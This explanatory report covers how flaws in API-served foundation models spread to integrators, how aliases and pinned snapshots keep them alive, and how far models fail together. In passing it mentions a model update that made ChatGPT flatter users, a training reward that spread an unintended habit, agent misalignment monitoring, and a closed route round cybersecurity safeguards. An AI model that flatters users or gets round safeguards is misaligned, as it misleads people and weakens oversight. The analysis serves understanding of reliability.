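# How foundation model flaws spread through API integrations and persist in pinned versions

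## Models served by API: aliases, snapshots and kinds of flaw

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves as the base of many different products. Most of the businesses behind those products pay another company, the provider, for access to a model that it runs. The provider is usually also the model's developer, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A business or programmer who builds a product on the model is an integrator. The integrator's software sends text to the model over the internet through an API (application programming interface) and receives text in return.

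Thousands of products rely on a few models served through APIs, including shopping assistants, coding tools, company workflows and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. A defect in one model can appear in every product that uses it. Releasing a corrected model may not fix the problem everywhere, because many integrators tie their product to one fixed version and keep using it after the provider has a better one. Most of the harm may therefore come after the first visible failure. How much more can follow depends on where the flaw is and how quickly several parties act.

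### One request, from product to model and back

Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for programmers, shows how to build a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products, stays on topic and prepares quotes. A customer might ask such a chatbot how much the family plan would cost them.

The product's own code, which belongs to the integrator, handles the question first. It collects the conversation so far, attaches a list of tools the model may call (here a price calculator), sets options such as the maximum length of the answer, and names the model that should reply. It puts the integrator's system prompt before all of this. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that changes the model's behaviour without changing the model. A support bot's system prompt might tell it to speak for the company, turn away unrelated questions and never promise a discount. *LLM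 Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of poor habits in software that calls language models, lists a missing system prompt as one of them, because answers without one become more generic and harder to control.

The provider then runs safety checks on the request. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that examines requests or answers and can block or reroute them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, so a user can ask for one model and get an answer from another. Providers can also monitor a model during a task. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced monitoring with GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, that looks for signs of misalignment while an agent is working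 and can stop the conversation for review.

The serving software then routes the request to a group of machines, which run the model. The model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The machines use the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again. Every customer of a given version uses the same weights, but not always the same hardware. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimisations.

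In this example, the model first answers with an instruction to run the price calculator. The product's code runs the calculator, sends the result to the model in a second request, receives a sentence containing the price and displays it to the customer. If the price is wrong, any of these layers could be responsible, and the customer cannot tell which.

### Aliases, snapshots and pinning

The model name in a product's request determines how much of this can change later. A snapshot is a dated model version whose weights the provider promises not to change, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time, such as `gpt-4o`. Pinning means naming a specific snapshot, so that model updates do not reach the product automatically. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, who use these same two names as examples, advise integrators to pin. They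 write that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice, and that nobody can afterwards trace an odd answer to a particular build of the model.

An alias points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses, which need not be the newest. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-4o* shows the alias `gpt-4o` pointing to the snapshot of August 6, 2024, although a later one from November exists. An integrator who replaced the alias with the name of the November snapshot would therefore be changing models as well as pinning the version.

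When a provider moves an alias, the older snapshot usually stays available for a while. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed `gpt-realtime-mini`, a voice model, to a snapshot dated December 15, and told anyone who needed the previous behaviour to request the October snapshot by name. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot, and recommended specific versions for production use.

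A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it "a common misconception" that the newer undated names move to the latest version. Some integrators have presumably pinned their products without knowing it and are waiting for a correction that will never arrive under the name they use.

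A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but not necessarily the software around them. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name and to publish any update under a new name, but it lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the parts that can change. It adds that if a product on a stable version starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change in this surrounding infrastructure. In February 2026, OpenAI also reworked the software that serves GPT-5.2, which made the model about 40% faster, and said the weights were unchanged. To help integrators spot such changes, OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint", a code in the response that identifies the configuration that produced it. Integrators can use the code to tell that something has changed, but not whether the answers got worse.

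### Four places where a flaw can sit

Because different parties control different layers, the location of a flaw settles who can repair it and what pinning does about it.

| Kind of flaw | Who can repair it | Effect of pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned in training | The provider, by training a new version; an integrator can only mask it | Shields a product from flaws in later versions; traps it with those of its own |
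| Gap in the safeguards | The provider, by adjusting or retraining a classifier | Usually none: the gap and the repair both reach pinned products |
| Fault in the serving software | The provider, on its own servers | None, for the same reason |
| Error in a product's prompt or settings | The integrator | None: the error lies outside the model |

In a well-documented case of the first kind, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a training reward meant to encourage that personality also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. As creature words became more common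 in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A bad habit in a model's weights is the plainest example of a model-wide flaw, a defect that can appear in any product using a given model version, whatever the product does. Integrators can't remove the habit through any setting in their own product. An instruction in the system prompt may suppress it, but they can do little more. Pinning a product to an older snapshot protects it from bad habits that arrive with a newer one, as in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. But a product pinned to the flawed snapshot keeps the flaw until somebody changes the model name in its code.

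A flaw in the safeguards around a model can affect as many integrations as a flaw in its weights, but can be fixed much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, accepting many false positives in order to catch dangerous requests. By August 2026 the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data, without changing Fable 5's weights. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%. Retraining a classifier can also create problems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier retrained in June closed one way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards but began to flag more harmless coding requests. Both changes would have reached integrators who had pinned a version for stability. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, however, because developers also train models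 to decline dangerous requests. A gap in that training is in the weights, so pinning preserves it like any other learned behaviour.

Faults in the serving software are harder to recognise, because the same model can work well on one machine and badly on another. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs degraded Claude's answers. According to InfoQ, one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted the output of some Google chips, and the third came from a hidden error in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code for those chips. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic says detailed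 reports from users helped it find that bug. The API was among the services affected, and specifying a full snapshot date in the request did not protect integrators. They received the repair without having to do anything.

To users, an error in a product's prompt or settings can look like a flaw in the model. In the spring of 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, but this time the model and the API were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the company's own products, chiefly its programming assistant, Claude Code. On March 4 the team lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on April 7. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, and it fixed this on April 10. On April 16 it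 added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, and it removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic was in effect an integrator of its own model here. Products that called the API directly were unaffected, but the problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other programmers use to build agents. Pinning a model version could not have prevented any of this, but it does help with diagnosis, because if the weights have not changed, engineers can start by checking the prompt, the settings and the servers.

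### The stages of a flaw's life

Someone introduces a flaw through a training reward, a classifier rule, a server update or a line in a prompt. Someone later notices it, and the same person or another, possibly at a different time, reports it to a party who can act. The responsible party corrects the flaw, and integrators then adopt the correction. The delay between the release of a corrected version and an integrator's move to it is the migration lag. Once no product runs the flawed version, the flaw remains only in the emails, records and code that the version produced.

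OpenAI first clearly saw its models' overuse of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI found the cause only in March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4. It then retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it came out in April with the habit intact. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its programming tool, but integrators calling GPT-5.5 through the API would have had to write their own. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-5.1 available until April 2027.

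A goblin in an answer does little harm, but the same delays would matter a great deal if the flaw produced wrong doses or insecure code. Suppose that products send a flawed version a million requests a day and that one answer in a thousand shows the flaw. That makes 1,000 bad answers a day, or 20,000 if the correction comes twenty days after the first visible failure. A repair to the serving software reaches every product at once and ends the problem, but if the fault is in the weights, bad answers continue until integrators move to another version. If traffic to the old version falls evenly to zero over 180 days, roughly the minimum notice that OpenAI normally gives before retiring a generally available model, another 90,000 bad answers follow. That second figure is the exposure, the number of flawed responses still produced after a fix exists, and in this example it is more than four times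 the number produced before the fix.

The last stage has no natural end, because a repair changes only later answers. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at reading images, and advised integrators to retry the affected workflows. Old outputs can also end up in the training data of new models. When OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that contained goblins and gremlins.

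## How a defect travels from one model into many products

Several companies may stand between a flawed model and the person who reads its answer. Each can change the model's input, block or rewrite its output, or pass the flaw on unchanged. How far a flaw spreads and who can trace it depend on its route through these companies. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw such arrangements as a graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to whatever depends on it. They point out that a developer knows the components it uses directly, sometimes knows what lies behind those, and generally doesn't know the whole graph.

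### Direct calls and cloud resale

The support chatbot in Anthropic's guide calls the provider's API directly, so its answers are subject to habits in the model's weights, gaps in the provider's classifiers and faults in its servers. The integrator knows which model its code specifies, and the provider knows which account sent the request, though not always what the product does with the reply. People outside those two companies often can't find out which model a product uses. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2024), an effort to document who builds on which model, found that many companies advertise generative AI, or name OpenAI as their supplier, without specifying the model. It calls these undisclosed links the "dark matter" of the supply chain. A customer who reads about a flaw in GPT-5.1 may be unable to find out whether their bank's chatbot uses that model.

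Integrators can also buy a model through a cloud platform, such as OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure. If the platform's copy has the same weights as the developer's, it also has the same flaws from training. But the cloud company may run the model on its own servers, with its own filters and release dates for new versions. A server fault or its repair can therefore affect only one sales channel, and an integrator who checks the developer's incident page could be reading about servers that never handled its requests. The cloud company knows who the buyers are, while the developer may know only that the platform offers its model.

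### Gateways, resellers and frameworks

A gateway gives an integrator a single interface to models from many providers. It passes on the flaws of whichever model responds, which may not be the one the integrator requested. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a gateway may substitute another model through misconfiguration, to control costs, or to deceive the buyer. When that happens, pinning fixes only the name in the request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that API users have no direct access to the weights or the machines that serve them, so the integrator can't inspect the model that responded.

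*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test for detecting model substitutions that no single response would reveal. It looks for answers untypical of the advertised model. The test used 143,955 responses from 26 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) that served the advertised model and seven that served substitutes. Most of the responses came through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms no more than 6.9% of the time.

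The risk is greatest with resellers that don't disclose where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such "shadow APIs" in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services, comparing the style of their answers with that of known models. Eleven failed the check and three more deviated substantially. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. A style match can't prove which model answered, and the findings may not hold for the other 14 services. Still, an integrator using one of the three could have reported a dangerous medical flaw in Gemini that Google could not have reproduced.

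Software frameworks carry a different risk. These code libraries, such as LangChain, let programmers chain model calls together and connect them to databases and tools. A framework can supply a prompt template or default model name that the integrator has never read. It can also have its own bugs, which can affect products that use different models. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of security vulnerabilities in 75 software projects for building and running language models, counted 33 vulnerabilities in frameworks of this kind and 10 in gateways.

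### Products inside products, and agents that call agents

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, offers a tool called Breeze that lets other businesses build agents by filling in templates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Breeze selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A business that builds an agent this way depends on OpenAI without calling its API, and has no model name of its own to pin. A flaw in the model passes through HubSpot's templates and then the business's settings before it reaches a customer. The business can't inspect the model's behaviour, HubSpot can't foresee every use of its tool, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

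Many vendors depend on the same few suppliers. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Apart from Chinese developers, only the leading AI companies ran their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between providers, so those customers can switch when one model goes wrong. The count doesn't measure market share, since it gives small and large products the same weight. It also doesn't show whether products with a common supplier fail on the same cases.

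Agents extend the chain when they call one another. Of the 30 products, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and six supported a standard for exchanges between agents. The calling agent receives a result that may not identify the model or snapshot that produced it. An integrator that has moved its own agent off a flawed version can therefore still receive that version's mistakes from a partner's agent. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that an agent can search for a suitable service while it is running, so the chain may differ from one task to the next. An integrator can't list such suppliers in advance and would have to log them as the agent works.

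### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples from one field. The new model starts with the old one's weights, including any flaws in them. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced which models were built from which on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Of the 109,211 models in their data, 98,436 (90.1%) descended from 161 models. Most chains were only one or two generations long, but one had 40. Anyone can trace a chain if each developer has named the parent model on the new model's page. But correcting the parent doesn't change its descendants, and the parent's developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

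Further training can weaken an inherited trait, but may not remove its effects. Hopkins and colleagues tested this with more than 10,000 small image classifiers, which had to tell water birds from land birds whatever the background. They trained base models under constraints of varying type and strictness on fairness between backgrounds, then fine-tuned each model under its own fairness constraints. Their mathematical analysis shows that a downstream developer can undo a constraint from the base model, but that doing so makes the model worse in some other respect. In the experiments, stricter constraints on the base model led to a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness after fine-tuning. Choices made when training the base model also mattered more than those made during fine-tuning.

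These were image classifiers, and the trait was a deliberate design choice, so the result is only suggestive for flaws in language models. It still gives an integrator a reason to test for more than the original complaint, because a fine-tuned model that no longer shows the flaw may have become worse at something else.

### What weakens or strengthens a flaw on the way

Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how the parts of an AI system can amplify or cancel out one another's effects. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to match, so a passing remark becomes a formal report. Testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem,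 because its response fits the information it received.

An added instruction can suppress a flaw, as OpenAI's line in Codex did with the goblins, or bring it out, as the prompt for the Nerdy personality did. Retrieved documents can also help or hurt. An up-to-date price list can correct a model's outdated prices, but if the model tends to trust any document it is given, each extra document is another chance for that flaw to appear.

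Filters work best on flaws that software can recognise. If the support chatbot sometimes misquotes prices, its code can compare every quote with the price calculator's output and hold back any that differ. The model would be as unreliable as before, but customers would not see the wrong prices. No such simple check exists for a plausible but mistaken summary of a contract. A human reviewer with the contract and enough time to read it might catch the mistake.

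Letting an agent act without review removes this last barrier. Staufer and colleagues found that the three command-line coding agents in their index asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk points such as payments. On six of the business platforms, an event such as an incoming email could trigger an agent to carry out a task with nobody involved. HubSpot's tool requires approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without approval.

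The software around a model can also cause harm by acting on the model's flawed output. Wang and colleagues linked 28 of the vulnerabilities in their study to programs that used a model's output without adequate checks. Code written by a model does nothing until it is run, but LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to a company's data, ran the model's Python code without checking it first. An attacker who could influence the prompt could therefore take over the server.

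When a bad result does get through, the company at the end of the chain may struggle to explain it. Hopkins and colleagues considered a hiring tool built on other firms' models, where each firm can explain only its own part. An explanation here is an estimate of how much each detail of an application affected the score. The tool's maker has to multiply its own estimates by its suppliers' estimates, and the researchers proved that the combined error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks, rejected applicants who followed the combined explanation had to change more to get a different result than those who had an explanation of the whole system.

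### One flawed call in 10,000

The number of calls in a task matters as much as the number of companies in the chain. Suppose one in 10,000 calls to a model version returns a flawed response. The probability that a task of *n* calls includes at least one flawed response is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is 0.05% for a customer question that takes five calls and 1.98% for an agent's task that takes 200. The agent's users therefore encounter the flaw about 40 times as often per task, even though the rate per call is the same. At about 6,900 calls, the probability reaches 50%.

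The formula assumes that every call carries the same risk and that the calls are independent, so one flawed answer does not change the chance of another. Calls are not independent if their flaws share a cause. If a particular customer file triggers the flaw, for example, every call that uses the file may go wrong. In the extreme case, either all 200 calls in a task are flawed or none are. Only one task in 10,000 is then affected, but all 200 of its answers are bad.

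When an early error steers later calls, the share of tasks with at least one flaw stays at 2%, because the error can only affect calls that come after it, but the affected tasks contain many more flaws. Suppose that after one flawed call, each later call has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. The first flaw falls, on average, about halfway through the task, so about 100 calls remain and about ten of them go wrong. A thousand tasks would then contain nearly 220 flawed calls instead of 20.

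*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's errors lead to more errors. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that the risk per call can rise during a long task and that 2% may be too low.

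Models that reason step by step before answering were not affected by the inserted mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the same finding in its review of earlier work, but it also cites a 2025 study in which models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the one-in-ten figure above is probably too pessimistic for them.

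Reasoning doesn't repair a wrong value that has already entered the task. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model added the new number correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. A model could therefore get every turn after a mistake right and still finish with the wrong total. Similarly, an agent that picks up the wrong account number on its third call can carry out the next 197 correctly and pay the wrong person. The integrator can prevent this without waiting for a better model by adding a check that compares the name and number before the payment.

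### What the supply-chain maps leave out

Estimating how many products share a flaw requires a map of which products use which model version. Bommasani and colleagues have recorded 112 datasets, 359 models and 97 applications from 117 organisations. They collect these largely by hand from research papers, company announcements and news coverage, and give priority to the most influential. Each model entry covers a whole family, so Llama 3 appears once for all its sizes. The records can show that an application depends on a model family, but not whether it uses a flawed snapshot or its replacement.

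They contrast this with the car industry, where US regulators can trace a faulty part to every manufacturer that used it and have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. They found no organisation with a comparable role for AI models.

Ma and colleagues studied a larger set of 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. Software libraries were easy to trace because applications often include a file that lists the libraries they need. The researchers matched these lists against public databases of security flaws and found that 49% of the applications relied on at least one library with a known vulnerability. For models, they had to use what developers chose to declare, and only 2,008 applications named any. Some of the other 1,851 may call a commercial API, but the researchers couldn't tell how many. They also had no database of model flaws, so they searched online discussions and confirmed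 325 reports.

Wang and colleagues selected the 529 vulnerabilities they studied from more than 4,000 records, filtering by date, relevance and duplication. About half were in the application layer, which includes user interfaces, frameworks and gateways. Fixes existed for 300, and 8% of those fixes didn't work. All 529 are faults in the software around models, so the count excludes flaws in the models themselves, such as a tendency to invent drug doses.

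The largest gap in this research is commercial API use. The code that names the model usually sits on an integrator's private servers, where outside researchers cannot collect it. The index by Staufer and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap, but it covers 30 products, relies mainly on public documents, and reports its main finding by model family. Providers have much better records because they can see which accounts call which version, but a single account may belong to a gateway or software vendor with thousands of customers. A provider can warn its account holders about a flawed snapshot, but it must rely on them to tell their own customers.

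## Whether products built on the same model fail together

The number of products using a flawed version limits how many can fail, but it doesn't determine how many will fail at once. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built in similar ways. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Researchers disagree about how well the comparison fits AI models, partly because they measure shared failure in different ways.

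### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose that each of N products has a probability p of a serious failure on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the products share a model, but the spread around that average depends on how closely their failures are linked. Let r be the correlation between any two products, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failing products is then

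N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Each product adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds r times as much. Because there are far more pairs than products, even a small r can add substantially to the variance. With 1,000 products and a failure probability of 0.01, the mean number of failures is 10 for any r, but the standard deviation is about 3 when r = 0, about 10 when r = 0.01 and about 55 when r = 0.3.

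Different patterns can produce that last figure. In one, an outage takes down all 1,000 products on 0.3% of days, about ten fail for separate reasons on 70% of days, and none fail on the rest. In another, a fault takes down about 307 products on 3.3% of days, and none fail on the rest. Both patterns have an average of 10 failures a day and a correlation of 0.3, but only the first includes days when every product fails.

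Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, a company that relies on pairwise correlations may underestimate how often all its models will fail together.

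The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, since these studies compare models rather than commercial products. The true value would also depend on the type of flaw. A server fault can hit every product in the same hour, but a flaw in the weights appears only when a request triggers it, so a tax adviser and a recipe app could share such a flaw for months without failing on the same day.

### A more accurate algorithm can lower welfare

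Monoculture can do harm even when nothing fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

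If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the list the first has already used, and any mistake in the list affects both hires. A recruiter would give the second firm an independent opinion, so if the algorithm were only as accurate as a recruiter, the second firm would do better with the recruiter.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where its accuracy just makes up for the lost second opinion. Beyond that point, each firm prefers the algorithm whatever its rival does. But each firm would also like its rival to keep using a recruiter, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Just past that point, both firms adopt the algorithm and together hire worse people than they would have with two recruiters.

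Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second. A less accurate rival must also leave better candidates for the other firm. The theorem doesn't cover every improvement in accuracy, since a nearly perfect shared algorithm would raise welfare. It also concerns firms competing for the same people, unlike two chatbots quoting prices to different customers.

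### Testing the component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the people being judged instead of the firms. They define "outcome homogenization" as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead all three to reject the same 0.1%. If all three actually reject the same 2%, the ratio is 20.

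Their component-sharing hypothesis is that this ratio rises when systems share training data or a foundation model. To test the effect of shared data, they trained simple classifiers for several tasks, such as predicting from census records whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained some classifiers on the same records and others on separate records. Sharing records generally but not always raised the ratio. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

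The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Image classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. For both images and text, the ratio was higher when the researchers left the shared model's weights alone and trained only a small classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. In the text experiments, changing less than 0.1% of the weights lowered the ratio about as much as full fine-tuning. Most API integrators leave the weights alone, so their setup is closest to the one with more shared failures. But they adapt models through prompts, which the experiments did not cover, and the experiments used far smaller models than today's.

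*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a reason why shared data can produce shared blind spots. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to some group. If a developer draws 10,000 training records at random, the chance that none come from the group is 37%. With 50,000 records, it falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, every model trained on those records may fail the same people. Retraining with a different random starting point can't supply the missing information, though retraining on the same data does help when a failure comes from chance in the training process. A new snapshot could therefore keep the old one's blind spots if it is trained on much the same data.

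### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 questions from HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

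When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face, against 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM the average was 60%, against 33%. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the r in the variance formula, which depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions.

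The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each shared trait adds to this agreement, with the other measured traits held constant.

| Trait of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 percentage points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

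On HELM, which includes the big commercial models, accuracy was associated with a far larger increase in error similarity than a shared developer was. In the résumé test, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance, while models whose ratings were closer to human ones again made more similar errors. The traits explained between 34% and 61% of the variation across the three datasets. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

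### Switching provider as a protection

Switching to another company's model should work well against flaws whose cause is specific to one provider. There is no reason to expect another provider's model to share a habit that came from one training reward at OpenAI, and a bug on Anthropic's servers does not affect Google's. The measurements make it more doubtful that switching helps with ordinary wrong answers, which models from different companies may share because their training data is similar or the task is difficult.

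Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models with publicly downloadable weights. They used small classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, errors had a correlation of 0.36 in same-family pairs and 0.26 in different-family pairs. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher in different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

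The gain was small partly because the individual models were often wrong, and two models that are often wrong will overlap a good deal by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation matters more when errors are rarer. Suppose an integrator's old and new models are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the new model would fail on 1% of the cases the old one got wrong. At a correlation of 0.36, it would fail on 37% of them. Changing to a different model family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce that to 27%.

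Estimates of the correlation vary widely. In Chen's tests on mixed subjects, it was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that answer differently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks was only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. An integrator can't infer much from which companies made the models and would have to test both models on the cases that went wrong.

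Such a test needs an independent answer key. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers, it gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes it would also have made.

Integrators can also run several models at once and take a majority vote. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five from 38 models by measuring how differently the models wrote. The measure relies on file compression, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability, a modest gain given that the integrator pays for five models instead of one.

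### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models may get the same question wrong because it is difficult. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to earlier measurements, including those of Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg co-wrote. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

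Jo and colleagues also explain why this is inconclusive. The method judges difficulty by how many models get a question wrong, so if every model fails a question because of a shared flaw, it classifies the question as hard and finds no monoculture. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation between the models looked like noise. The correlation appeared only when other companies' models were added for comparison. The researchers prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

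They leave the question open for HELM. For the Hugging Face models, they conclude that some monoculture exists, because the models form two clusters that match the models' origins better than their skill in particular subjects. Tieman and Markou's results also suggest that question difficulty does not fully explain shared wrong answers. They compared each pair's shared wrong answers with how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. Even after accounting for this, pairs that wrote more alike shared more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the link was modest.

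Whether a wrong answer came from a shared flaw or a hard question matters to the integrator, though it makes little difference to the person harmed. Switching to a different model may avoid a shared flaw, but if every available model gets the question wrong, the product needs a human reviewer or has to decline to answer.

### One person rejected everywhere, many systems failing at once

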